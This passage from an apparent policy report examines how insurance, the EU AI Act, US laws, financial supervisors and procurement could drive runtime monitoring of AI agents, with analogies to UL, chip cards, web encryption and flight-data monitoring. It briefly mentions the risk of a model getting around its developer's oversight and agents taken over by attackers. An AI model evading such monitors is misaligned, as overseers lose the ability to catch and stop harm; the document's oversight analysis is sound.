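Insurers have solved a similar problem by paying for the tests themselves. In 1894, when electricity was a new cause of fires, American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL). It wrote safety standards for electrical equipment, tested products and certified those that passed. No general law required UL's mark, but insurers came to rely on it and retailers looked for it when choosing what to stock. Building and electrical codes later required certification by UL or a similar body for some products.

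UL has a standard for arc-fault circuit interrupters, which resemble runtime monitors. They monitor the current in a building's wiring and cut the power when they detect dangerous sparking. UL studied the technology in 1995 and published the standard in late 1996, and the US electrical code adopted a requirement in 1999. Government engineers estimated that the devices could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Trout and colleagues report that home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Newer wiring and appliances may explain part of that 27% drop, and many older homes don't have the devices.

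UL is a better precedent for agent monitoring than cyber insurance, because it gave every insurer and buyer the same independent evidence of quality. A laboratory that ran the planted-failure tests suggested earlier could provide the same kind of evidence for monitors. But unlike the appliances UL tests, an agent may get a new model or new tools within weeks of a test, so the laboratory would have to keep repeating its tests. Repeated testing is also the aim of AIUC-1.

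The early insurers also had a stronger incentive because they paid customers directly when a building burned down, whether or not anyone was to blame. An insurer covering an AI agent's harm to outsiders pays only if the victim's claim succeeds. The insurers' laboratory supplied the standard for the arc-fault device, but the electrical code made the device compulsory.

### When every customer uses the same model

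House fires are also easier to insure than agent failures because most fires happen separately. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google provide the models for more than 80% of business deployments, so a fault in one model could affect thousands of policyholders at once.

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 2% chance of a $1 million claim every year. It expects to pay $20 million a year. If the failures are independent, $35 million will be enough in almost any year. If all the customers use one model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in most years but owes $1 billion about once every 50 years. The average is the same, but the insurer must have $1 billion available. If holding that extra capital costs 8% a year, the premiums before profit are as follows.

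| | Without monitors | With monitors | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers fail independently | $21,200 | $8,800 | 58% |
| Customers all fail together | $98,400 | $87,400 | 11% |

The monitors in the table stop 60% of failures. If customers' failures are independent, this also reduces the loss the insurer has to prepare for in its worst year, to about $18 million. If all customers fail together and use the same kind of monitor, the monitors either all catch the fault or all miss it. The insurer still needs $1 billion for the times they miss it, so it can't offer much of a discount. Xu and colleagues similarly conclude, using mathematics, that adding customers doesn't remove a risk they all share, however well the insurer prices each customer's coverage.

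A monitoring tool can itself cause losses at many companies at once. In 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's endpoint detection software disabled computers around the world. Estimates of the insured losses ranged from $400 million to $1.5 billion. If insurers all required the same agent monitor, they could create a similar risk.

Many companies reduce the danger by keeping a second developer's model ready as a backup, and developers can reduce it further by fixing faults quickly. Simple rules that don't rely on a model, such as a cap on payments, could also stop a faulty agent whatever caused the fault. An insurer might reasonably reward such rules more than a monitor built on the same model as the agent.

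So far, insurers have mostly limited their potential payouts by keeping policy limits low and excluding some large failures by model developers. This is cheaper than supervising thousands of customers, none of whom can repair the model. Trout and colleagues support excluding such failures for now, but note that an insurer can apply the exclusion only if it can tell whether the model or the customer's setup was at fault. To find out, the insurer may have to examine the trace and run the same request through the model again. Even an insurer that excludes these failures therefore has a reason to require good records, though not necessarily a monitor that can stop the agent.

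## Laws and supervisors that require monitoring

A mandate (a legal rule that requires a safety tool or practice) can influence companies that lawsuits and insurers don't, including start-ups with too few assets to pay damages. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring runtime monitoring of AI agents in general, but the relevant duties don't start until December 2027 and don't cover the most common agents. New American AI laws mostly concern model developers. Financial supervisors have the most practical power over deployers today, and they can apply rules that predate AI agents.

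### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act is a 2024 regulation that places heavier duties on riskier AI systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI amended it in July 2026. The Act doesn't mention agents by name, so an agent's duties depend on what it is for. The Act defines the "provider" as whoever develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name, which for an agent usually means the agent provider. The table covers the duties for high-risk systems that matter most for monitoring. It is based on Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended text.

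| Article | Who | Duty | Live detection or intervention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its life | No, records only |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it in use and stop it | Yes, but not necessarily by automated means |
| 19 and 26 | Provider and deployer | Keep the logs they control for at least six months | No, records only |
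| 26 | Deployer | Assign trained overseers, monitor operation, and suspend use if the system presents a risk | Yes, but with no set speed or method |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse performance data after release | No, later review is enough |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | No, the harm has already happened |

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires the logs to help identify risky situations, support the provider's later reviews and let the deployer monitor the system. The Act prescribes specific fields only for remote biometric identification. It doesn't require tamper-proof logs, but Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026) points out that a log someone could secretly edit would be poor evidence. (Its author is building a tool for signing logs.) The provider also has to explain to deployers how to collect and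 interpret the logs, which should ease deployers' current shortage of information.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to notice anomalies, override its output and halt it with a "stop" button or similar means, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Some agents on sale today might not meet this requirement, such as the four in the AI Agent Index that act on their own and have no documented way to stop them. But the article doesn't mention automated monitors, and one attentive employee watching a slow agent could probably satisfy it.

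In *Article 14 at runtime* (2026), a post on a European Commission forum, Sirkkavaara, who develops an open-source monitoring tool, argues that agents need more than that. An agent allowed to read, export and delete data, for example, can cause harm through a series of actions that each look innocent. Sirkkavaara concludes that for every consequential action, the system must record a decision to allow it, refuse it or refer it to a person. Remy Wehrung, another forum member, objects that the first question should be why anyone gave the agent all three permissions, and that regulators don't review every keystroke of a bank's employees. Sirkkavaara replies that banks do score every transaction automatically and refer only a few to staff.

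Article 14 of the EU AI Act ties human oversight to a system's risks, autonomy and context, so it doesn't support a duty to check every action of every system. But nobody can effectively oversee an agent that acts faster than a person can read unless software picks out what needs attention. The article therefore probably requires some runtime monitoring of fast, high-risk agents in practice, though no court has decided this yet.

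Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to monitor a system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the monitoring they must do depends largely on what the provider writes in those instructions. A deployer with reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. The Act doesn't set a deadline for noticing the problem, so a company that reviewed its logs once a week might comply, even though its agent could cause harm for up to a week before the review.

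A bank that follows the internal governance rules in EU financial law automatically satisfies the duty to monitor operation. For the bank in the earlier example, its financial supervisor's expectations would therefore matter more than Article 26.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to study how their systems perform after release, but they could comply with monthly analysis instead of runtime monitoring. The Act originally required the Commission to issue a binding template for providers' monitoring plans by February 2026. The amended Act calls only for guidance that includes a template, by September 2027.

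Article 73 usually requires serious incidents to be reported within 15 days, or within ten after a death and two after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to property and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A discriminatory rejection by the bank's agent could therefore count, while a small payment to the wrong account probably wouldn't. The 15-day limit runs from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, so it never starts for incidents that neither notices.

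### Which agents count as high-risk

An agent is high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes evaluating people's creditworthiness, selecting job applicants, deciding who gets public benefits, pricing life and health insurance, and dispatching emergency services. Some safety components of regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices, are also high-risk.

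Writing software and answering customers' questions aren't on the list, so coding and customer-service agents usually fall outside the high-risk class. That leaves out a large share of what agents do, since software engineering made up almost half of agents' tool calls in the Anthropic usage data described earlier. Companies with customer-service chatbots have had to tell customers that they are dealing with AI since 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency*, but this duty doesn't involve monitoring.

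An agent can become high-risk when its purpose changes. A customer-service agent that also decides who gets a loan would be covered, as would a coding agent intended to serve as a safety component in running the electricity supply. A provider can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks that don't materially influence a decision, unless the system profiles people. Help Net Security says this exemption is hard to claim for an agent that calls tools and acts on the results.

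The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make the high-risk class wider than the list suggests. Under the draft, which won't be binding even when final, a product's intended purpose depends on everything the provider publishes about it, including advertising. If a provider presents an agent as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the agent counts as high-risk when such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them only in the terms of service isn't enough. DLA Piper (2026) notes that many providers of general-purpose AI advertise uses in recruitment or public-sector decisions. These providers would have to change their marketing or accept the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

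Splitting a system into several agents doesn't avoid high-risk status under the EU's draft guidelines. If some agents gather data and another system makes the decision, the guidelines treat them all as one system, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). Having a person approve the result doesn't remove the high-risk status either, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*.

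Deployers can also take on a provider's duties without meaning to. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives the example of using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose. A company that used an AI office assistant to screen job applicants could become responsible for its logging and oversight features as well as for monitoring it.

The bank's onboarding agent is high-risk under the Act if it evaluates an individual's creditworthiness. It probably isn't if it only confirms the applicant's identity and opens an ordinary account, because the Act excludes identity verification from its biometric category and fraud detection from its credit category. The tasks the bank gives the agent could therefore determine whether the duties apply.

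### The delay and the missing standards

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Serious-incident reporting for these systems starts on the same dates, according to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka.

A system already on the market before its compliance date stays exempt until its design changes significantly. Providers therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027 and avoid major changes afterwards. This loophole may be small for agents, since an agent whose design never changed would soon be outdated. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

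One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The Act states its requirements in general terms, and a company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply. Without one, it has to work out for itself what counts as adequate logging or oversight. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By then they had finished one standard and were still developing the rest.

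The finished standard, EN 18286:2026, covers providers' quality management, the subject of Article 17 (Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026)). Article 17 requires a provider to have procedures for post-market monitoring and incident reporting, and the standard can help show that they exist. It doesn't give a presumption of compliance with the articles on logging or human oversight. A draft standard on those two subjects, prEN 18229-1, was unfinished in April, according to Help Net Security. In November, the EU's ombudsman asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies work (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

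A specification from the European standards body ETSI would suit agents better than a one-time audit. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* (2026) describes how it works. A company turns each legal requirement into something software can measure and sets a threshold for it. The software then collects evidence from the live system on a schedule or when a component such as the model changes. If a result misses its threshold, the company corrects the problem, and the next cycle tests whether the correction worked. These compliance checks wouldn't stop a bad payment, but they could show that a monitor had stopped working after an update.

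National authorities will enforce most of the high-risk rules, and financial supervisors will normally do so for banks. The Commission's AI Office alone is responsible for most AI systems developed by the same company as the model they run on, which would include Claude Code. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On 29 August, the office sent its first formal requests for information, and in some of them it asked model developers how they monitor their models after release (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). The requests show that the office has some interest in monitoring, but they don't cover a retailer that uses an agent.

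### What binds companies in the United States

None of the main federal and state measures on advanced AI requires an ordinary deployer to monitor its agents as they run.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Whom it covers | Does it reach deployers' runtime monitoring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 executive order | Voluntary framework | Developers of the most capable models | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Developers of the largest models | No |
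| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, due to apply from January 2027 | Developers of the largest models | No |
| FRONTIER Act and MONITOR Act | Proposed | Developers of the most advanced models | No |
| AI AGENT Act | Discussion draft | Providers of agents that act for consumers on large platforms | Only through a duty to keep records |

The executive order asks developers to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaims any licensing requirement. In practice, compliance may not be entirely voluntary. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) notes that the Commerce Department used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw two models for almost three weeks. This gives developers a reason to cooperate before a release, but it doesn't affect what a bank does with an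 agent afterwards.

California's law requires developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and build the largest models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around their oversight. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's law is similar but requires reports within 72 hours. Both laws encourage developers to monitor their own agents, which is relevant to cases like the break-in at Hugging Face. Neither imposes duties on the thousands of companies that use the models in their businesses.

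The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would create a federal regulator that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model is released, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Despite its name, the Act isn't about runtime monitoring by deployers. A regulator deciding whether to approve a release can't account for the permissions each customer will later give an agent.

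Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, published as a discussion draft on 29 June 2026, comes closer. It covers "custodial user agents", which a consumer authorises to shop, manage accounts or do other things on large online platforms. Providers would have to register these agents with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), keep real-time records of what the agents do and let users see those records, according to *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026). An agent couldn't pass its authority to another agent without the user's permission. Providers could also obtain certification from independent bodies. A court or regulator would presume that a certified provider had met its duties unless someone showed otherwise.

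The draft would require a live record but not live detection. A user might find out an hour later that the agent had bought the wrong flight, but would have the trace without suing for it, which would make complaints much easier to prove. Goodman cautions that verifying whether an agent has stayed faithful to its user is a very hard technical problem. The draft wouldn't cover the bank's onboarding agent, because it works for the bank. Biometric Update's *US Senator’s draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents* reports that Warner has separately asked the Treasury to develop rules for agents in finance.

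### Financial supervisors

Financial companies already have to control how they do business, whether people, ordinary software or agents do the work. Their supervisors can therefore demand monitoring without waiting for an AI law.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American brokers. Its Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a system of supervision reasonably designed to comply with securities law, and FINRA has told firms that its rules apply to AI as they do to other technology. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, from December 2025, suggests that firms consider how to monitor an AI agent's access to systems and data, how to track its actions, when a person should step in, and how to restrict what it can do. These suggestions are not new rules, but a broker that ignored them and then harmed its customers would have difficulty arguing that its supervision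 was reasonable.

American bank regulators examine banks regularly and can order them to stop unsafe or unsound practices. Banks also have to verify new customers' identities and report suspicious transactions. If an AI agent that opens accounts skips the identity check, the bank has broken the rule regardless of which monitoring software it bought. The bank therefore has a strong reason to automatically block any account opening that skips the check, but less reason to check whether the agent rejects applicants fairly.

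Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has so far preferred to apply its existing rules to AI. Its Consumer Duty requires firms to monitor the outcomes their retail customers get, and the senior managers' regime can hold a named person responsible for failures. A firm could comply with the Consumer Duty by reviewing outcomes every quarter, so the duty is not a general requirement for runtime monitoring. However, a manager whose career could end because of an agent's mistakes may want more than a quarterly review.

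The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, has the most explicit requirement for live detection. It requires banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial companies to have mechanisms that promptly detect anomalous activity in their information systems, with alert thresholds and automatic alerts to the staff who respond to incidents. They must also report major incidents to their supervisors and send the first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of them.

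DORA would apply if a bank's agent deleted customer records, flooded a payment system or was taken over by an attacker. It probably wouldn't apply if the agent worked normally but made bad decisions, such as turning down a creditworthy applicant, because the law defines an incident as something that compromises the security of information systems. DORA's detection rules also weren't written for agents, and a bank might meet them with tools that watch its network without tracking the purpose of an agent's actions.

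Supervisors have two advantages over lawmakers. They can raise their expectations as monitoring improves, and they can inspect a company before anything goes wrong. Their main limitation is that they cover only finance and a few other sectors, so a software company or an online shop can give an agent wide permissions without any supervisor asking about it.

### Singapore and China

Singapore's IMDA framework, introduced earlier, is some of the most detailed government guidance on agents. It recommends a gradual rollout followed by continuous monitoring and testing, with alerts for unusual behaviour and a way to intervene. Companies don't have to follow it, but they remain legally responsible for what their agents do. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the financial supervisor, proposed AI risk guidelines that would cover agents and ask financial institutions to monitor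 AI throughout its use. Guidelines aren't law, but a bank has good reason to follow those issued by the authority that licenses it.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI are binding, but they mainly concern content. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If users break the law with the service, the provider must restrict or suspend them and keep records. In practice, providers can hardly meet these duties to intervene without automated checks. The measures apply to services offered to the public in China, so they don't cover a company that uses an agent only internally. They also wouldn't require anyone to detect an agent's mistakes, such as paying the wrong supplier.

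### Requiring a tool, a result or a record

A law could require companies to install a monitor, to keep harm below some level, or to store traces. The running example, in which 20 of a company's million runs go badly wrong each year, shows the weakness of each approach.

If a law only requires companies to have a monitor, an inspector can easily check that they do. But as with a lax safe harbour, a company would buy the monitor that never raises an alarm, for $45,000 a year, instead of the working one for $345,000. To prevent this, the law would have to require something specific, such as a hold on large payments or a minimum share of planted failures caught.

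Suppose the regulator instead requires a result, and fines the company $100,000 for each serious failure it learns about. The company can then choose the cheapest way to prevent failures, which might be to take away the agent's permission to make payments. But the fines could punish the company for monitoring, because better records can reveal more failures to the regulator. If the regulator learns of only two of the 20 failures that happen without a monitor, the fines total $200,000. With a monitor, there are only eight failures, but if the records reveal four of them, the fines rise to $400,000.

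*Requiring a record.* Keeping traces doesn't prevent failures, but it makes other rules work better. If the company has to keep traces anyway, and the regulator learns of half of all failures with or without a monitor, installing a monitor cuts the company's fines from $1 million to $400,000. After counting its own savings and the extra cost, the company gains $535,000.

A duty to keep records also makes monitoring slightly cheaper, because the company has already paid the $40,000 for logging. If there are no fines, the false-alarm rate at which the company breaks even rises from 1.3% to about 1.6%. The change is small, but it would apply to every company the rule covers.

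The AI Act mostly requires record-keeping, and it also requires that people be able to intervene. That seems a reasonable start while nobody can reliably measure how well monitors work. The law would be much stronger if regulators also tested whether the intervention works. For now, the best approach is probably to require traces broadly for agents that can cause serious harm and to block a few specific irreversible actions.

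### Government purchasing

Governments can also require monitoring when they buy AI agents. They can do this without imposing new duties on private companies, and monitoring can spread beyond the public sector if suppliers find it easier to sell everyone the same product.

The US government already requires one group of deployers, federal agencies, to monitor some of their AI systems. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must monitor these systems continuously and provide human oversight with suitable fail-safes, or stop using them. A companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, directs agencies to write contracts that let them monitor how an AI system performs. The rules allow waivers, and they don't set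 a minimum detection rate or a time limit for stopping a bad action.

Governments could demand more in their purchasing conditions without much difficulty. An agency could ask bidders to supply traces in a common format, let outside software pause an action, and pass a test with planted failures. The test would also address the lemons problem, because a supplier could show its result to private customers. The effect would be weaker for products that governments rarely buy, such as shopping agents. A small supplier might also decide that government contracts weren't worth the paperwork.

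### Licensed private regulators

Regulators often know less about new technology than the companies they regulate. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose having private companies do much of the regulating. The government decides what results it wants and licenses private regulators that can achieve them. Each AI company must buy regulation from a licensed regulator of its choice. The private regulators write detailed rules, inspect their clients and compete to find cheaper or better methods. The government checks their results and can take away their licences.

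The government might allow agents no more than ten serious failures affecting outsiders per million runs. One licensed regulator might require software monitors, while another might rely on strict limits on permissions. A company could pick whichever regulator suited its agents.

This arrangement would also make failure rates easier to measure. A company with 50,000 runs a year would be allowed half a failure a year on average, so one good or bad year would be weak evidence of its true failure rate. A private regulator with 200 such clients would oversee ten million runs a year. If its clients had 200 failures instead of the permitted 100, the government could be fairly sure that the regulator's methods were inadequate.

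Companies might choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking results, but it would have to learn about failures that both the company and its private regulator would prefer to hide. The scheme also needs enough licensed regulators to compete with each other and enough government experts to supervise them. California's SB 813, described earlier, would have used private certifiers in a similar way, but as a voluntary route to legal protection. Hadfield and Clark's scheme is compulsory, so careless companies couldn't stay out as they could have under that bill. The scheme would probably be too elaborate for deployers with one or two simple agents.

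### Objections to mandates

*Companies may comply only on paper.* Even supporters of mandates acknowledge this risk. Sirkkavaara gives the examples of a log that nobody reads, a dashboard that shows only monthly averages and a review queue that flags everything. An inspector who read only documents would mistake each of these for oversight. Testing the live system is the best answer. An inspector could plant ten failures and measure how many the company stopped and how long it took. This would cost more than checking paperwork. An authority with a few dozen staff could test only a small number of companies, so it should start with the agents that can do the most harm.

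*Small companies may not be able to afford it.* Some compliance costs, such as writing procedures and training a responsible person, are much the same for companies of any size. If they come to $100,000 a year, that is 20% of what the company in the example spends on running its agent. A company with 50,000 runs spends only $25,000 on its agent, so compliance would cost four times as much as the agent. If its agent failed at the same rate, a monitor that stopped 60% of failures would save the company and outsiders $48,000 a year, less than half the cost of compliance.

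According to Orrick, the July amendment extended some of the AI Act's relief for small companies to firms with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets. These firms can use simpler documentation and face lower caps on fines. Relief based on company size is sensible for paperwork, but size is a poor guide to how much harm an agent can do. The start-up described earlier could cause a $10 million loss with only $500,000 in assets. A full exemption would suit a small company whose agent drafts newsletters, but not one whose agent moves other people's money. Bundled monitoring from large suppliers should also reduce the cost for small deployers.

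*The law may lock in immature methods.* The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group generally sceptical of heavy regulation, argues for standards over prescriptive mandates. A standard can be a general legal duty, such as taking reasonable care, or a technical specification that experts write and revise. Either can usually adapt faster than a statute that names a particular tool. The evidence on monitoring supports this concern, because computing costs have fallen sharply and a detector that works well on one kind of agent may be useless on another. A law requiring an early design could have made companies pay for an expensive or useless monitor for years.

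But flexible standards have drawbacks too. The AI Act already avoids naming tools and leaves the detail to technical standards. Those standards were late, which helped delay the duties themselves by a year or more. Meanwhile, companies didn't know exactly what they would have to build.

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow explains that a precise rule takes more work to write than a general standard but less work to follow, because every company and court has to work out what a standard means. A precise rule is therefore more worthwhile when the same situation comes up often. This suggests using rules for some parts of monitoring and standards for others. "Don't open an account before the identity check" works well as a rule because it applies to thousands of similar cases and won't become outdated when detectors improve. Whether an agent judged an unusual applicant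 fairly is better left to a standard.

*Monitoring may invade privacy.* An agent's trace can contain customers' finances, employees' messages and confidential documents. A law that made companies keep all of it would give thieves a new target and employers a new way to watch their staff. Data-protection law overrides the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs where the two conflict, which protects people but leaves companies to decide how much to delete.

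Companies can reduce the problem by recording that an identity check happened without keeping a copy of the passport, restricting who reads traces, and deleting routine traces once the minimum period ends. These measures work well for checking simple rules but less well for detecting discrimination, because a reviewer can't tell whether a rejection was fair without seeing much of the information the agent used. For those decisions, it seems better to keep the data under tight access controls, since rejected applicants need the evidence.

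## Other industries: safety tools that spread without a legal mandate

No law yet requires most deployers to monitor their agents, but four other safety tools spread in the United States before any law there required them: chip payment cards, encrypted websites, airline flight-data monitoring and automatic emergency braking. Chip cards and encrypted websites reached most of their markets within about four years. Flight-data monitoring, which most resembles the use of agent traces, had reached only about a third of airlines after more than a decade.

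### Chip payment cards

The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds fixed data, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each payment, which makes copied data nearly useless for a counterfeit card. The chip protects a payment only if the shop's terminal can read it.

Banks paid for the cards and shops paid for the terminals, which often cost a few hundred dollars each. Banks got most of the benefit because they usually covered losses from counterfeit cards. A shop that upgraded was therefore paying to prevent someone else's loss, much like a deployer whose monitor mainly protects outsiders. Meanwhile, the number of fraudulent credit card payments more than doubled, from 14.0 million in 2012 to 30.4 million in 2015, according to the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018).

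On 1 October 2015, Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks changed who paid for counterfeit card fraud. If a thief used a counterfeit copy of a chip card at a shop without a chip terminal, the shop now bore almost all of the loss, when before it had borne almost none. If the shop had a chip terminal but the bank had issued a card without a chip, the bank bore the loss. Nobody had to sue or prove carelessness, because the network's records showed whether the terminal could read chips.

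In September 2015, 392,000 American merchant locations accepted Visa chip cards, probably less than a tenth of storefronts. By March 2017, just over 2 million did, or 44% of storefronts, according to Visa (2017). Later updates put the share at 59% in December 2017 (Visa 2017), 68% in December 2018 (Visa 2018) and 80% in June 2019 (Visa 2019).

It took nearly four years partly because many shops had little to lose. In 2015, fraud accounted for $12.17 of every $10,000 spent by card in person, according to slides from the Federal Reserve (2018). A shop with $500,000 in card sales would have lost about $600 a year at that rate, even if every case had involved a counterfeit card. An electronics store that attracted thieves had a much stronger reason to hurry. Petrol stations, which had to replace or refit their pumps, got extensions from the networks until April 2021.

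According to Visa, counterfeit fraud in March 2019 was 87% lower than in September 2015 at merchants that had upgraded, and 62% lower across all American merchants. The second figure is the better measure because thieves can move from upgraded merchants to the others.

Fraudsters can also move online, where customers type in the card number and the chip offers no protection. Between 2015 and 2016, the fraud rate for in-person payments fell from $12.17 to $9.34 per $10,000, while the rate for remote payments rose from $15.45 to $18.71. The overall card fraud rate barely changed, according to the Federal Reserve (2018). Some of the online increase might have happened anyway, and these figures cover only the first full year of the change. But they suggest that monitoring some agents could push attackers toward unmonitored ones. This is less of a concern for an agent's own mistakes, because monitoring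 at one company doesn't shift them to another.

### Web encryption and certificate logs

Encryption stops others on a network from reading or altering what passes between a browser and a website. To use it, the site needs a certificate, a file from a company called a certificate authority confirming that an encryption key belongs to that web address. Until 2015 most certificates cost money, and site owners had to install and renew them by hand. Much of the benefit went to visitors rather than the owners who paid, and few visitors checked whether a site was encrypted.

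Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, removed most of the cost. In December 2015 it began offering the public free certificates, along with software that could install and renew them automatically. Its sponsors included Mozilla, Cisco and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and its 2018 budget was only about $3 million. This is close to Varian's best-shot case, in which one good contribution can serve everyone.

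Browser makers then pressured websites to encrypt their pages. In January 2017, Google's Chrome began to label unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers. In July 2018, it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. A shop that didn't encrypt its pages couldn't stop customers who used Chrome from seeing the warning.

About 40% of the pages that Firefox users loaded were encrypted at the end of 2015. The share reached 67% at the end of 2017 and 77% a year later, according to Let's Encrypt's annual letters, which use Mozilla's data. Most of the growth came before Chrome began showing a warning on every unencrypted page. Free certificates probably explain much of this growth, though site owners also knew the warning was coming, and Google had slightly favoured encrypted sites in search results since 2014.

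It's harder to say how much harm this prevented, because nobody has a good count of the passwords and messages that thieves intercepted before and after. Encryption clearly made interception more difficult, but it doesn't show that a website is trustworthy. A certificate confirms who controls a web address, and criminals can control one as easily as banks can. By late 2020, more than four in five phishing sites (fake sites that collect people's passwords) used encryption too, according to the Anti-Phishing Working Group.

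Certificate authorities can also fail. In 2011, an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, created false certificates for Google and other sites, and somebody used one to spy on people in Iran. Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs to which anyone can add entries but from which nobody can remove them unnoticed. It works in three steps:

1. The authority submits a new certificate to several logs, and each log returns a signed receipt.
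2. The browser checks for the receipts when someone visits the site and refuses to connect normally if they are missing.
3. Website owners search the logs for certificates that somebody has issued in their name without permission.

The log operators, including Google, paid for the logs, and the authorities paid the smaller cost of submitting certificates. Website owners and their visitors got most of the benefit. Chrome required receipts for all new certificates from the end of April 2018, and Apple followed in October. Authorities had little choice, since hardly anyone would buy a certificate that a leading browser rejected.

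The logs make a false certificate much harder to hide, though they don't prevent one from being issued. In 2015, Google found that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. After further problems, Chrome gradually stopped trusting Symantec's certificates, and the company sold that business.

Companies couldn't copy the third step, because a public log of complete agent traces would expose customers' private data, but they could copy the receipts. A bank could send an outside log a short code computed from each trace instead of the trace itself. In a later dispute, the code would show whether anyone had altered the trace. But an applicant whom the bank's agent wrongly rejected would still need the bank or a court to open the trace.

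### Airline flight-data monitoring

Modern airliners record hundreds of measurements, such as altitude, speed and throttle settings. Investigators have long used these records after crashes, and in flight-data monitoring, airlines also study the records of ordinary flights. *Aviation Safety*, a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, describes the process in the 1990s. Staff periodically removed a disk from the aircraft, and a computer checked the data for 40 to 80 kinds of event, such as an unusually fast descent before landing. A team then investigated the cases that exceeded the airline's limits and proposed corrections. This practice is the closest parallel to monitoring agent traces, although it covers only logging and detection. The software analyzes the data after the plane has landed and can't take over a flight.

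Airlines paid for the equipment and analysts needed to monitor flight data, and both they and their passengers benefited from it. According to the GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1997), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that a programme for 50 aircraft would cost about $760,000 a year and save $1.65 million in fuel, engine maintenance and accident costs. The estimate was preliminary, and the FAA was promoting the programme. Despite the projected savings, only four American airlines monitored flight data in 1997, compared with about 33 foreign ones.

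The main obstacle was airlines' and pilots' fear that the FAA would use the data to punish them, that journalists could obtain it through freedom-of-information requests, and that claimants could demand it in lawsuits. If the FAA's estimate was even roughly right, this fear outweighed the prospect of saving twice what the programme cost. Deployers of AI agents face a similar problem, because claimants can also demand agent traces in lawsuits.

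The FAA first tried subsidies. In 1995 it started a three-year, $5.5 million demonstration project that bought recorders for 15 Boeing 737s at each of three airlines. The agency decided not to require monitoring, and the project's manager told the GAO that a mandate would stifle innovation and probably produce minimal compliance.

Even with subsidies, airlines and pilots' associations said they wouldn't continue without legal protection from punishment, and in 2000 Congress directed the FAA to propose it. The resulting rule, the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), barred the agency from using the data to punish an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In return, the airline had to get its programme approved, tell the FAA about corrections it made and supply summary statistics. If an airline failed to correct a safety problem, the FAA could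 withdraw approval, which would end the protection for future data.

The rule didn't stop claimants from seeking the data in lawsuits, so it was narrower than the protected reporting for agents discussed earlier. A separate law limited public disclosure.

Adoption grew slowly after the rule. In 2009, after a crash near Buffalo killed 50 people, the FAA asked airlines to commit to several safety practices, including flight-data monitoring. *AeroSafety World* (2009) reported that 93% of American carriers made written commitments. But the FAA's *Voluntary Safety Programs* (2011) reported that only 33 of 94 airlines, or 35%, had a flight-data monitoring programme in January 2011.

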